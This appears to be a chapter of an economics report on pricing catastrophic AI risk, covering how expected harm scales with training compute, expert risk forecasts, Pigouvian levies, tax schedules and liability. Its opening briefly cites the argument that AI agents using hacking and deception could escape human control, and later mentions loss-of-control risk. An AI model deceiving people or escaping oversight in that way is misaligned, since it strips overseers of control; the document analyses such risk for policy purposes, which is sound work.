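Yoshua Bengio and colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that both parts of expected harm rise with compute. An AI agent needs certain abilities, such as hacking and deception, before it can escape human control, so more compute makes an escape more likely. Other abilities, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots, increase the damage it could do afterwards. If they are right, the loss L is also a function of compute, and the slope has two terms:

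H′(F) = p′(F) × L(F) + p(F) × L′(F)

The elasticity of expected harm with respect to compute is the sum of the elasticities of the probability and the loss. If the probability and the loss each rise with the square root of compute, their product rises in proportion to compute, and the levy is $100 per block. An authority that treated the loss as fixed would charge $50 per block.

Some forecasters have estimated how risk changes with capability, though not with compute. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

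| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Turning this into a harm elasticity requires a guess at how much more compute the rapid scenario uses. If it uses ten times as much, a fivefold rise in risk implies an elasticity of 0.7 and a levy of $70. If it uses a hundred times as much, the elasticity is 0.35 and the levy is $35. The comparison is loose because a world with rapid progress would probably also have different algorithms, politics and safety research.

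Even so, the forecasts are evidence against the saturating curve. People who expect much more capable systems to carry five times the risk do not think the danger has already levelled off, unless they expect those systems to need hardly any more compute. Given the forecasts and the capability data, an elasticity between about one third and one seems a reasonable working range, or roughly $35 to $100 per block in the example. The steeper quadratic curve remains possible, particularly if both the probability and the size of the loss grow with capability.

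### What the legal thresholds assume

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate, but they contain no estimate of how fast expected harm rises with compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can extend the same duties to models below the threshold. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 frontier AI law uses the same threshold and counts the compute used for later fine-tuning.

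A threshold of this kind assumes that compute is good enough for a first sorting of models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute as an initial filter, which works because more compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk. Officials can also measure compute, often before a developer has finished the model. Unlike the filter, a levy requires an accurate estimate of how much more dangerous a model with twice the compute is.

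The legal lines at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP determine when duties apply. A legislator could reasonably choose such a line even if risk rose smoothly through it, so the lines are not evidence of a sharp threshold in harm. Raising the line from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would matter far more on some curves than on others. If a year's training used only 10^26 FLOP, total expected harm would be $100 million on the quadratic curve, $10 billion on the proportional curve, $49 billion on the saturating curve and $333 billion on the logarithmic one. The largest recent runs are well above both lines, so the lines don't help determine the rate to charge at the frontier.

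### How likely a catastrophe is

The worked example assumes a 1% chance of catastrophe from one year of frontier training. No survey covers that probability, and the closest figures need some conversion.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, a 1% risk by 2030 is about 0.2% a year over the four and a half years after the survey, and the rise to 5% by 2050 is also about 0.2% a year. In the slow scenario, the risk up to 2030 is only about 0.02% a year. The example's 1% is therefore about five times the median expert's figure for rapid progress and fifty times the figure for slow progress. These forecasts cover every way AI might cause the catastrophe, including through existing models, so the risk from a single year's training is smaller still. But they count only disasters that kill more than 800 million people, which would be far worse than a loss of $100 trillion.

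Smaller disasters are much more likely but add little to the levy, since nearly all of the expected harm in the example comes from much larger losses. The same panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The panel puts the chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, or some 3% a year. An event that does exactly $100 billion of damage would then add $3 billion a year to the expected harm, or 30 cents per block.

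AI researchers gave higher figures in a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, three of the four wordings used for the issue produced a median of 5%, and the other produced a median of 10%. Without a date, a 5% risk could mean 0.25% a year for twenty years or 0.05% a year for a century.

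Expected harm is proportional to probability, so an authority that gave every respondent equal weight would base its levy on the mean estimate. That levy would be more than three times as high as one based on the median, mostly because a minority of researchers are very worried. Using the median would ignore how high those researchers' estimates are.

The estimates depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, before the event began. Those people had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and they answered a slightly different question than the researchers did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of experts have similar problems, because the wording substantially changes the answers and the sample may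 overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### How large the loss is

A loss of $100 trillion is small for a catastrophe that kills people in large numbers. US agencies value an average life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules, so ten million deaths would amount to a loss of about $100 trillion, even without property damage.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same value to the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head. For about 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. The implied L for the United States alone is $3,400 trillion, 34 times the figure in the example. Using it would raise every levy in the first table by the same factor.

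The average value of a life worldwide depends on how one values lives in poorer countries. If that value rises in proportion to income, a common but contested assumption, the average is about $1.7 million. A disaster that killed 800 million people would then cost about $1,400 trillion. At the 0.2% annual risk implied by the rapid scenario, expected harm would be $2.8 trillion a year, nearly three times the example's $1 trillion. The example therefore uses too high a probability and too low a loss, and these errors partly cancel.

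Jones's main question is how much society should spend on reducing the risk, which is a different amount from the expected loss. His rule for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s / (1 − s) = (elasticity of risk with respect to spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of remaining life in years of consumption)

The product of the last two factors is the total expected harm. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, it is 1.8 years of consumption. The first factor, an elasticity, converts this total into a marginal quantity, just as the harm elasticity converts an average rate into a marginal one. If 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, the elasticity is 0.01 and society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

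Jones's full model is more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. At baseline, unlimited spending could eliminate half of the 1% risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is half as large, the best share falls to 8.3%. If one future generation as large as the present one also counts, which triples the value at stake in the model, the share rises to 29.5%. A corrective levy would triple in that case because it is proportional to the loss, whereas the best level of safety spending rises by less because its returns diminish.

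Nobody knows these parameters, so Jones also runs ten million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs, when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. For instance, if the initial risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay at baseline, the best amount is zero, even though avoiding a 0.1% chance of death is worth $10,000 per person. Total expected harm can therefore be very large even when the first dollar spent on reducing it is not worthwhile.

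In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner come closer to valuing the whole risk. They compare a world with risky advanced AI to one where people give up part of their consumption every year to guarantee a good outcome. Even if the probability of doom is around 1%, the low end of AI experts' estimates, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption. This figure is for removing the risk entirely, so it is no guide to how much to charge for one more FLOP or to the value of a safety programme that removes only part of the risk.

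None of these large numbers depends on giving weight to distant generations. Jones's baseline gives them none, and Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. A government could therefore use a loss estimate well above $100 trillion without deciding how much to value people who may live thousands of years from now.

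### Errors that move both prices and errors that move only one

A tenfold change in either input changes the levy tenfold, whatever the shape of the curve.

| Harm curve | p or L ten times lower | Worked example | p or L ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Quadratic | $20 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Logarithmic | $1.45 | $14.50 | $145 |
| Saturating | $0.34 | $3.40 | $34 |

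If both inputs are ten times too low, the right levy is a hundred times higher. A block of compute costs about $1.40 in the example, so even a levy of $0.34, at the low end of the table, would raise the cost of training by about a quarter. A levy of $2,000 would make training more than a thousand times as expensive.

If L is wrong by some factor, the marginal and total figures are both wrong by that factor. If the loss is $1,000 trillion, total expected harm is $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, and the marginal levy on the logarithmic curve is $145 instead of $14.50. The levy still recovers 14.5% of the total. The same is true if the probability is wrong by the same factor at every level of compute. Uncertainty about the size of a catastrophe therefore makes the level of the levy uncertain, but it does not favour either a marginal rate or one that covers total expected harm.

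A constant background risk raises total expected harm without changing the slope of the curve, because the risk is the same however much developers train. Suppose that models already in use carry a 1% chance of the same catastrophe this year, on top of the 1% from new training. Total expected harm from AI is then $2 trillion, or $200 per block of the year's compute instead of $100. On the logarithmic curve, the marginal levy stays at $14.50 but now recovers only 7% of the total. A levy set to cover that total would charge this year's developers for danger that earlier training created, much as Fries's $484 carbon price charges future emitters for past emissions.

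The marginal rate avoids this error only if the authority estimates the slope directly. If it takes total harm from a survey and multiplies the average per unit of compute by an assumed elasticity, any background risk in the survey answers inflates the marginal rate too. In the forecasts for 2050, the median expert expects a 5% risk with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. If the 1% would remain without any further frontier training, that training accounts for only four of the five percentage points, and a levy calculated from all five would be 25% too high.

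## Training runs too large to count as marginal

A motorist who pays a marginal tax rate on every litre of petrol pays almost exactly for the harm the car adds, because one car barely changes the total. A frontier run can make up a large part of a year's compute, so a developer charged the marginal rate may pay far too little or far too much. A tax schedule that follows the harm curve corrects this for a single developer. It is harder to apply to several developers, because the harm each one adds depends on what its rivals do, and in some cases each can truthfully say that its own run adds no harm.

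### What a flat rate charges for a large run

Suppose expected harm follows the logarithmic curve, so each tenfold increase in compute adds $333 billion. Rivals have already used 10^27 FLOP this year, and a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^27, which would bring the total to 10^28. The developer will either do the full run or not train at all, because a smaller run would not produce the model it wants.

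At 10^28 FLOP the marginal rate is about $14.50 per block of 10^18 FLOP, so the developer pays about $130 billion for its nine billion blocks. The run adds H(10^28) − H(10^27) = $1,000 billion − $667 billion = $333 billion in expected harm. If the run is worth $200 billion to the developer after compute costs, the developer goes ahead and keeps about $70 billion, while society has a net expected loss of $133 billion.

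The bill is too low because the rate is based only on the harm from the last block of the run. The first block does about $145 of harm, ten times as much as the last. A tax authority that fixed its rate before the run began might charge $145 for every block, or $1.3 trillion in all. That would stop runs worth almost four times the harm they add.

On the quadratic curve, the marginal levy overcharges instead. The rivals' 10^27 FLOP cause $10 billion of expected harm, and the planned run adds $990 billion. But the marginal rate at 10^28 FLOP is $200 per block, so the developer would owe $1.8 trillion. A run worth $1.5 trillion would not go ahead, although society would gain $510 billion from it.

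The gap between the levy and the harm a run adds depends on the run's share of the year's compute. The table gives the levy as a percentage of that harm, with the rate set at marginal harm once the run is complete.

| Run's share of the year's compute | Logarithmic curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 103% |
| 10% | 95% | 105% |
| 50% | 72% | 133% |
| 90% | 39% | 182% |

For a run the size of Grok 4's (first row), the 3% error is trivial next to the uncertainty about the curve. The error becomes serious only if one run makes up about half of the total. The projected size of a single run in 2028 makes that conceivable, though rivals' compute would presumably grow too.

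*Efficiency in Pollution Control in the Short and Long Runs* (Collinge and Oates, 1982) describes the same difficulty for a large polluter. Efficiency requires that the firm's last unit of output be worth its cost and that its total output be worth its total cost, counting harm to others in both costs. A flat tax at a rate equal to marginal damage guarantees only the first condition. The tax can drive out a firm whose output is worth more than it costs society if marginal damage rises with output, and can attract firms whose output is worth less than it costs society if marginal damage falls.

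### A schedule that follows the harm curve

The tax on expected harm that Kaplow and Shavell recommend avoids this problem, because it is a schedule whose rate changes with the amount of pollution. For a developer whose rivals have used R FLOP, the bill for a run of f FLOP would be

T(f) = H(R + f) − H(R)

which is the run's incremental expected harm. On the logarithmic curve, with R at 10^27, the developer owes $100 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP and $333 billion for one of 9 × 10^27. It gives up the run worth $200 billion and would go ahead with one worth $400 billion. If it can also choose the size of the run, it pays the correct rate on each further block.

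Collinge and Oates mention a simpler version that keeps the flat rate and adds or subtracts a fixed sum. In the example, the developer would pay $203 billion on top of its $130 billion on the logarithmic curve, or get back $810 billion of its $1.8 trillion on the quadratic one. They doubt this would have much appeal as policy. The refund would be hard to defend because it would go to the company behind the year's largest and most dangerous run.

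A schedule of rising rates is no harder to administer than an income tax, but it requires more confidence about the shape of the curve. In an appendix to their proposal for a tax on training data, Sammet and Wale consider a fee that starts low and climbs steeply near the size at which models become dangerous. Suppose the fee at that size is $1 trillion, and a new method then halves the number of parameters a dangerous model needs. A proportional fee on the smaller model would still be $500 billion, but a very steep one might be only $1 million. They choose the proportional fee partly for this reason. Kaplow and Shavell would answer that the schedule should follow *expected* harm, which rises gradually when nobody knows where the danger begins.

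### Weitzman's case for a limit

The best-known argument against a tax in these circumstances is that a government should instead cap an activity whose harm rises steeply. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed when this is right. In the model, the government must set either one price or one quantity before it knows what cutting back would cost firms. A price leads firms to do too much or too little of the activity if the government misjudges that cost, while a quantity keeps them at the planned amount even when a different amount would have been better.

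Applied to training, Weitzman's formula becomes

advantage of a flat tax over a limit = σ² × (b − h) / (2b²)

where b is how fast the marginal benefit of compute falls, h is how fast marginal harm rises, and σ is the typical error in the government's estimate of marginal benefit. The limit is better when h is greater than b. If harm rises steeply, a tax that lets training overshoot does a great deal of damage. If marginal benefit is nearly flat, a small mistake in the tax produces a very large overshoot.

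On the benefit curve used earlier, the government believes that the first block of the year is worth $300 and that the value falls by $30 with every billion blocks. The first block is actually worth either $240 or $360, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. On the quadratic curve, marginal harm rises by $20 with every billion blocks. The best flat levy is $120 and the best limit is 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The last column of the table triples expected harm at every level of compute, which raises the best levy to $200 and lowers the best limit to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

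| Policy | Average benefit minus harm, quadratic curve | The same with three times the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Flat levy | $920 billion | $440 billion |
| Fixed limit | $900 billion | $500 billion |
| Schedule equal to expected harm | $936 billion | $520 billion |

With three times the harm, h exceeds b and the limit beats the flat levy, as Weitzman's formula predicts. The schedule beats both policies in both columns. Under it, a developer whose training is unusually valuable does more of it and pays a higher rate, which is exactly what the government would have wanted if it had known the benefits.

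Kaplow and Shavell's main reply is that Weitzman's result depends on allowing the tax only one rate, and they see little reason for that restriction. Weitzman chose single prices and quantities because they are "simple messages, easily comprehended, traditionally employed, and frequently contrasted". He conceded that nothing in principle rules out a whole schedule, but assumed that more complicated signals would be impractical.

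Kaplow and Shavell add that a government confined to a flat tax can still infer firms' costs from how much they pollute at each rate, and adjust the rate. Under a limit, firms do what the government tells them, so it learns nothing about their costs from their behaviour. Kaplow and Shavell also reject the idea that limits are better in an emergency, because officials can announce a new rate as quickly as a new limit.

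For a single developer, Kaplow and Shavell seem to have the stronger argument. I would qualify the part about learning, however, because it depends on the kind of harm. A government that sets its first rate for smog too low can correct it later, but it may not have that chance after an AI catastrophe.

 

Weitzman points out that when an emergency rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, it would be foolish to name a price and wait to see how many turn up. Likewise, a government that knew of a sharp danger threshold in training compute would do best to forbid crossing it. This is consistent with Kaplow and Shavell's argument, because a limit is itself a tax schedule that charges nothing up to some amount and a prohibitive rate beyond it. Weitzman also finds that prices work better when there are many producers with independent costs, since a common price shifts production to the cheapest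 of them. Frontier developers are few and use similar methods, so that advantage is probably small here.

### Entry and the number of developers

A tax can also change the number of firms in an industry. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, study an industry of identical firms, which new firms enter until profits fall to zero. Competition pushes each firm to the size at which its average cost is lowest. A tax per unit of output raises the cost of every unit equally, so it doesn't change that size. But size may affect the harm. If a steel furnace pollutes mainly when it starts up, for instance, a few large plants do less damage than many small ones.

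Suppose that each training run carries a separate risk, and that its expected harm rises with the square of its compute. If one run of 10^28 FLOP causes $1 trillion of expected harm, a run of 10^27 FLOP causes $10 billion. Ten of these smaller runs use the same total compute as the large one but cause $100 billion of expected harm in all. A levy with a single rate per FLOP would charge the same amount in both cases.

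Carlton and Loury would combine the tax with a lump-sum charge or subsidy for each firm. The firm pays the charge if, at the best scale, its average damage falls as it grows, and receives the subsidy if average damage rises. The government can pay the subsidy by exempting part of the firm's output from the tax. When each firm's damage is proportional to its output raised to the power a, with a above 1, the exempt share is 1 − 1/a. With a = 2, a run of 10^28 FLOP would pay the $200 rate on half of its ten billion blocks. With a = ½, it would pay $50 on every block plus a fixed charge of $500 billion. In both cases the total is $1 trillion, which equals the run's expected harm.

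The economist Robert Kohn objected that this is a problem with taxing output, not with taxing pollution. His *A General Equilibrium Analysis of the Optimal Number of Firms* (1985) models one industry whose emissions lower the productivity of another. Under perfect competition, a tax on emissions at the marginal rate produces the right number of firms with no lump sum. According to Wikipedia's *Pigovian tax*, Carlton and Loury replied that they had meant a tax on output, and argued that each kind of tax is sufficient in some cases.

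Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, agrees with Kohn and explains why, when marginal damage rises, small firms should pay more than the damage they do. The excess is rent for using the environment's scarce capacity to absorb waste, much as tenants pay rent for land that costs its owner nothing to provide.

The objection applies to AI if one large training run is more dangerous than ten small ones with the same total compute. In that case, a FLOP is like a tonne of steel, and the levy needs Carlton and Loury's correction. If expected harm depends only on the year's total compute, a FLOP is like a tonne of emissions, and small developers need no lump sum.

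Neither Kohn nor Spulber extends the result to large firms. Kohn at first argued that taxes set to recover total damage drove out too many firms. Kohn (1986) corrects this in *The Rate of Emission and the Optimal Scale of the Polluting Firm*, explaining that too many firms leave when a firm's departure would remove much less damage than the firm pays in tax. Spulber says that a large entrant's total charge should equal the area under the marginal damage curve, as in Kaplow and Shavell's schedule.

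A large newcomer also displaces some of its rivals' training. On the quadratic curve, with the first block worth $300 as before, existing developers use 6 × 10^27 FLOP at a levy of $120. If a newcomer then needs 2 × 10^27 FLOP for one run, marginal harm rises, so the levy increases to $144 and the existing developers cut back to 5.2 × 10^27.

| Effect of the newcomer's run | Amount |
|---|---|
| Added expected harm, after rivals cut back | $158 billion |
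| Benefit lost from rivals' cancelled training | $106 billion |
| Total cost to others | $264 billion |
| What a flat levy of $144 would charge | $288 billion |

Collinge and Oates noticed this displacement cost, which they thought earlier work had missed. Their tradable permits carry fees that rise along the harm curve, and the newcomer pays these fees and also buys permits from its rivals. In this example it pays $264 billion in total, so a run worth $275 billion would rightly go ahead, but the flat levy would stop it.

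Because developers can reduce risk through safety work as well as by training less, there is another way to overcharge them. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, models firms that choose both their output and the probability of an accident. If the government taxes output and accident probability at their marginal contributions to expected harm, firms make the right choices in the short run but pay too much in total, so too few stay in the industry. For example, if a run's expected harm of $100 billion is proportional both to its compute and to its accident probability, a compute levy collects $100 billion and a charge on accident probability collects another $100 billion. In Hamilton's model, liability for the actual harm avoids the double charge if accidents at different firms are independent and firms can pay for the harm, but they cannot pay for a catastrophe.

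### When rivals make a run look harmless

Kaplow and Shavell admit that their schedule cannot work perfectly when several firms cause the harm together, because each firm's bill depends on the others' totals, which the firm does not know when it decides. In one solution they describe, every firm reports in advance how much it would pollute at each tax rate. The government adds up the reports, finds the rate that equals marginal harm at the resulting total, and tells each firm its quantity and its bill. This works almost perfectly with many firms. With only a handful of frontier developers, each could influence the rate by misreporting, so the government would need a more elaborate scheme.

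The separate bills also don't add up to total expected harm. If two developers use 5 × 10^27 FLOP each, total expected harm is $1 trillion on either curve. On the logarithmic curve, removing one developer's compute lowers that total by $100 billion, so together they pay $200 billion. On the quadratic curve, removing one developer's compute lowers it by $750 billion, so together they pay $1.5 trillion.

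This leaves a loophole on the logarithmic curve. The developer with the run of 9 × 10^27 FLOP could divide the run between two subsidiaries, each of which counts the other as a rival. The combined bill would fall from $333 billion to about $173 billion, or to about $137 billion with ten subsidiaries. To prevent this, the authority would have to treat companies under common control as one.

In the extreme case, the risk depends only on the largest run, because the danger comes from the most capable model and an equally capable one adds nothing. For example, if two developers each train with 10^28 FLOP and total expected harm is $1 trillion, cancelling either run would leave that total unchanged. Each developer's incremental harm is therefore zero, and so is the sum of the two.

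Both developers' claims are true, but a levy based on them can keep society in a bad position. Suppose each run is worth $400 billion. Society would be $200 billion better off with neither run than with both. But a developer whose rival is training owes nothing, so if both are training, neither has a reason to stop. If neither had started, the first to train would owe $1 trillion, so neither would start. Either situation can persist, and a levy on incremental harm does nothing to move the industry from the first to the second.

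The contributions can also add up to far more than the total. For example, one developer alone might train safely, while two would race and cut back on testing, creating a 1% chance of catastrophe and $1 trillion of expected harm. Removing either developer would remove all of that harm, so each contributes $1 trillion and the contributions sum to $2 trillion, twice the total.

Charging both developers the full $1 trillion leads to the right decision, though it may look like double counting. If each run is worth $700 billion, society gains $700 billion from one run but only $400 billion from two. A developer facing a $1 trillion bill would not join a rival who was already training. If the government split the total and charged each developer $500 billion, both would go ahead. A government that needs the payments to add up to the total must divide it by some other rule, and the shares may then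 no longer give developers the right incentives.

### Marginal risk in developers' safety frameworks

Developers already consider incremental harm in their safety frameworks, which are their policies for identifying, assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that legislation increasingly uses such frameworks as a point of reference. How a company defines the risk it adds can therefore influence the law.

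 The comparison in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is with established risk management in AI and other industries.

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frameworks especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than just offering a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds it generally sensible to compare a model with a world in which people have no AI model. It is more critical of the newer practice of companies comparing their models with those of their competitors.

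Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI justify this by saying that stricter safeguards would not meaningfully reduce the overall risk then. GovAI points out that to make this claim credibly, a company would have to assess the other model's capabilities and verify that its safeguards are weaker, and it may not have the information to do so.

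Better information would not fully solve the problem. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and a terrorist will use whichever has the weaker safeguards. The risk is 1% if either model is poorly protected and 0.1% if both are well protected. If both companies have weak safeguards, each can show that improving its own would not reduce the risk, although improving both would reduce it by nine tenths. This is the same problem as in the case of the two equal runs, but with safeguards instead of compute.

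The argument from competitors' behaviour is plausible for misuse, because an attacker can switch to another company's model, but much less so for loss of control. A rival's poor security does not make a company's own model any less likely to escape.

If a tax authority let developers choose the baseline, each would choose the one that made its contribution to expected harm smallest. The authority could instead calculate each run's incremental harm itself, and separately compare expected harm with all developers' training runs to expected harm with none. Only the second comparison would show that two runs, each with an incremental harm of zero, together cause $1 trillion of expected harm.

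### Charging the first to pass the frontier

The commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal who contrasted AI developers with motorists also suggested a different levy, meant to charge the company that advances the frontier more than those that follow it. Developers would pay for any new model with at least 30% as many parameters as the current leading model, in proportion to how far it exceeded that threshold. The commenter calls the details purely illustrative.

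If risk depends only on the largest run, a version of this idea charges for exactly the total harm. A developer that sets a new record pays for the harm its run adds beyond the old record, and a developer that only matches the record pays nothing. Suppose the logarithmic curve applies to the largest run, and the record rises from 10^25 to 10^26, 10^27 and then 10^28 FLOP. Each record-setter pays about $333 billion, and the three payments add up to the full $1 trillion. A record-setter can't avoid the charge by pointing to a rival's equal run, because the order of the runs determines who pays.

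The commenter's formula is less effective at separating leaders from followers. If the leading model has 100 billion parameters, the threshold is 30 billion, and a developer that trains a trillion-parameter model pays the levy on 970 billion. The threshold then rises to 300 billion, so a follower that trains a model of the same size still pays on 700 billion, only 28% less. After a smaller advance, from 100 to 120 billion parameters, the follower's discount is 7%. The threshold would have to equal the record to exempt followers that only match it. The levy should also be based on compute or measured capability instead of parameters, so that it follows the harm curve.

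A levy on the record-setter also rewards waiting. Suppose an advance adds $333 billion of expected harm and is worth $150 billion to each of three developers, whether they lead or follow. The advance is worth making, because their combined gain of $450 billion exceeds the harm. But no developer would pay a $333 billion levy for a $150 billion benefit, so all three would wait for someone else to go first. People who want to slow AI development may see this delay as an advantage, but it is inefficient. The developers could avoid it by splitting the levy, if the law allowed them to make such an agreement.

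The greater weakness is the assumption that followers are harmless. A second developer at the frontier may have worse safeguards than the first, and its presence may push both to move faster. In the racing example, the developer that arrives second creates all of the danger, so a levy on the record-setter would charge the wrong company. The commenter claims only that each follower adds *somewhat* less risk than the leader. That supports a discount for followers. The size of the discount would depend on how much of the risk comes from the most capable model and how much from the number of developers training at that level. The commenter also doubts that a tax is the right tool for so few companies, and would rather require them to get permission from an international body before training a model beyond a set size.

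## When the full cost has to be collected

A corrective levy can work without raising any particular sum, but a government that wants to compensate victims, insure against a loss or pay for prevention needs a specific amount. In the worked example, full compensation after a catastrophe would take $100 trillion. Insurance would take premiums of $1 trillion a year, and another source of money to cover the shortfall if the catastrophe came early. Prevention costs whatever inspectors and safety research cost, and a programme of $1 billion a year needs a levy of only 10 cents per 10^18 FLOP. Only the insurance premiums equal total expected harm. Liability law can lead to the same price without anyone having to calculate it.

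### What an injurer expects to pay

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, even if they were careful. A developer whose run adds a 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss would expect to pay $1 trillion, the run's total expected harm. The marginal incentive is also right, because a larger run that raised the chance to 1.1% would add $100 billion to both the expected harm and the expected bill. The developer faces the same expected charge as under Kaplow and Shavell's tax schedule, but nobody has to estimate a harm curve, because a court only measures harm that has already happened.

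Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, compares taxing harmful activities with holding injurers liable for harm. In the first version of the model, some injurers do more expected harm per unit of activity than others, but the state can't tell them apart. Oil tankers with strong and weak hulls are an example. The best tax is then the average expected harm per unit, which is too high for the safe injurers and too low for the dangerous ones. Liability adjusts to each injurer automatically, but some victims never sue because they can't trace the harm or it is too small to be worth a lawsuit. An injurer who expects half of the victims to sue behaves as if the activity were half as dangerous.

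Suppose two developers each have the benefit curve used earlier, which starts at $300 per block of 10^18 FLOP. One causes $50 of expected harm per block and the other causes $150. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best possible outcome.

| Share of harm that victims recover | Tax of $100 alone | Liability alone | Liability plus the best tax | Best tax alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
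| 100% | $83 billion | none | none | none |
| 80% | $83 billion | $17 billion | $3 billion | $20 |
| 50% | $83 billion | $104 billion | $21 billion | $50 |
| 1% | $83 billion | $408 billion | $82 billion | $99 |

Liability alone works better than the tax here if victims recover more than about 55% of the harm. Using both is better than using either alone, and Shavell shows that the state should then apply liability in full and use the tax only for the harm that liability doesn't cover. In a second version of the model, injurers can take precautions that the tax authority can't observe, and a tax on activity alone gives them no reason to do so. The best combination is again full liability, with a tax equal to the share of expected harm for which injurers would not be held liable.

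Harm in this model is proportional to activity, so marginal and average harm are equal and the result does not show which should set the tax rate. When harm is not proportional to activity, the efficient top-up is the uncollected share of *marginal* harm. On the logarithmic curve, if victims recover 1% of the harm, the top-up is about $14 per block.

### When nobody can pay or sue

The last row of the table resembles an AI catastrophe. Even a trillion-dollar developer could pay only 1% of the loss, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue and no court. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios like these, where compensation is not feasible.

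Shavell's companion paper, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*, lists injurers' inability to pay among the things that weaken liability. This weakens a tax less because a tax charges for expected harm, which a firm can often afford even when it could never pay for the actual loss. But frontier developers could not pay $1 trillion a year either.

Insurance only slightly extends a firm's ability to pay. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says current policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million per life, that would cover a thousand deaths.

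American law has another gap, even when a firm could afford to pay for the harm it causes. Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that a victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This means naming a precaution, other than not building the system, that would have prevented the injury. Courts could impose strict liability by treating the training of unpredictable systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, or legislatures could impose it directly.

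### Damages for what nearly happened

Weil proposes charging developers early for harm whose damages could not be collected afterward. If an AI system causes an accident that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the worse outcome.

In the interview, Weil imagines a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life and with eight billion people alive, the expected cost is $1 billion for the first risk and $80 billion for the second. A developer that had to pay $81 billion for taking these risks would weigh them properly.

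But the smaller accident may never happen, so the award has to be larger to make up for that chance. If the accident had a 10% chance of happening, the award has to be $810 billion for the developer to expect to pay $81 billion. If the chance was 1%, the award has to be $8.1 trillion, which the company again can't pay. Weil's scheme therefore works best for dangers that give frequent warnings. Weil accepts this in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, which lists uninsurable risks without such "warning shots" as a weakness of liability. Weil also describes a case where one company's progress pushes its rivals to hurry, and holding that company responsible for the harm they then do would be neither feasible nor appropriate.

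Developers may also work hard to prevent small, embarrassing accidents and do little about large ones. Weil would therefore base punitive damages on how much precautions against the actual accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler formula, in which damages grow with the number of warning signs present from a fixed checklist. That would leave juries less discretion, but Weil considers it arbitrary and doubts that the items are yes-or-no questions.

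The legal obstacles are considerable. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages, and no precedent bases them on harm that never occurred. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come from legislation than from the courts. A legislature could also set the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

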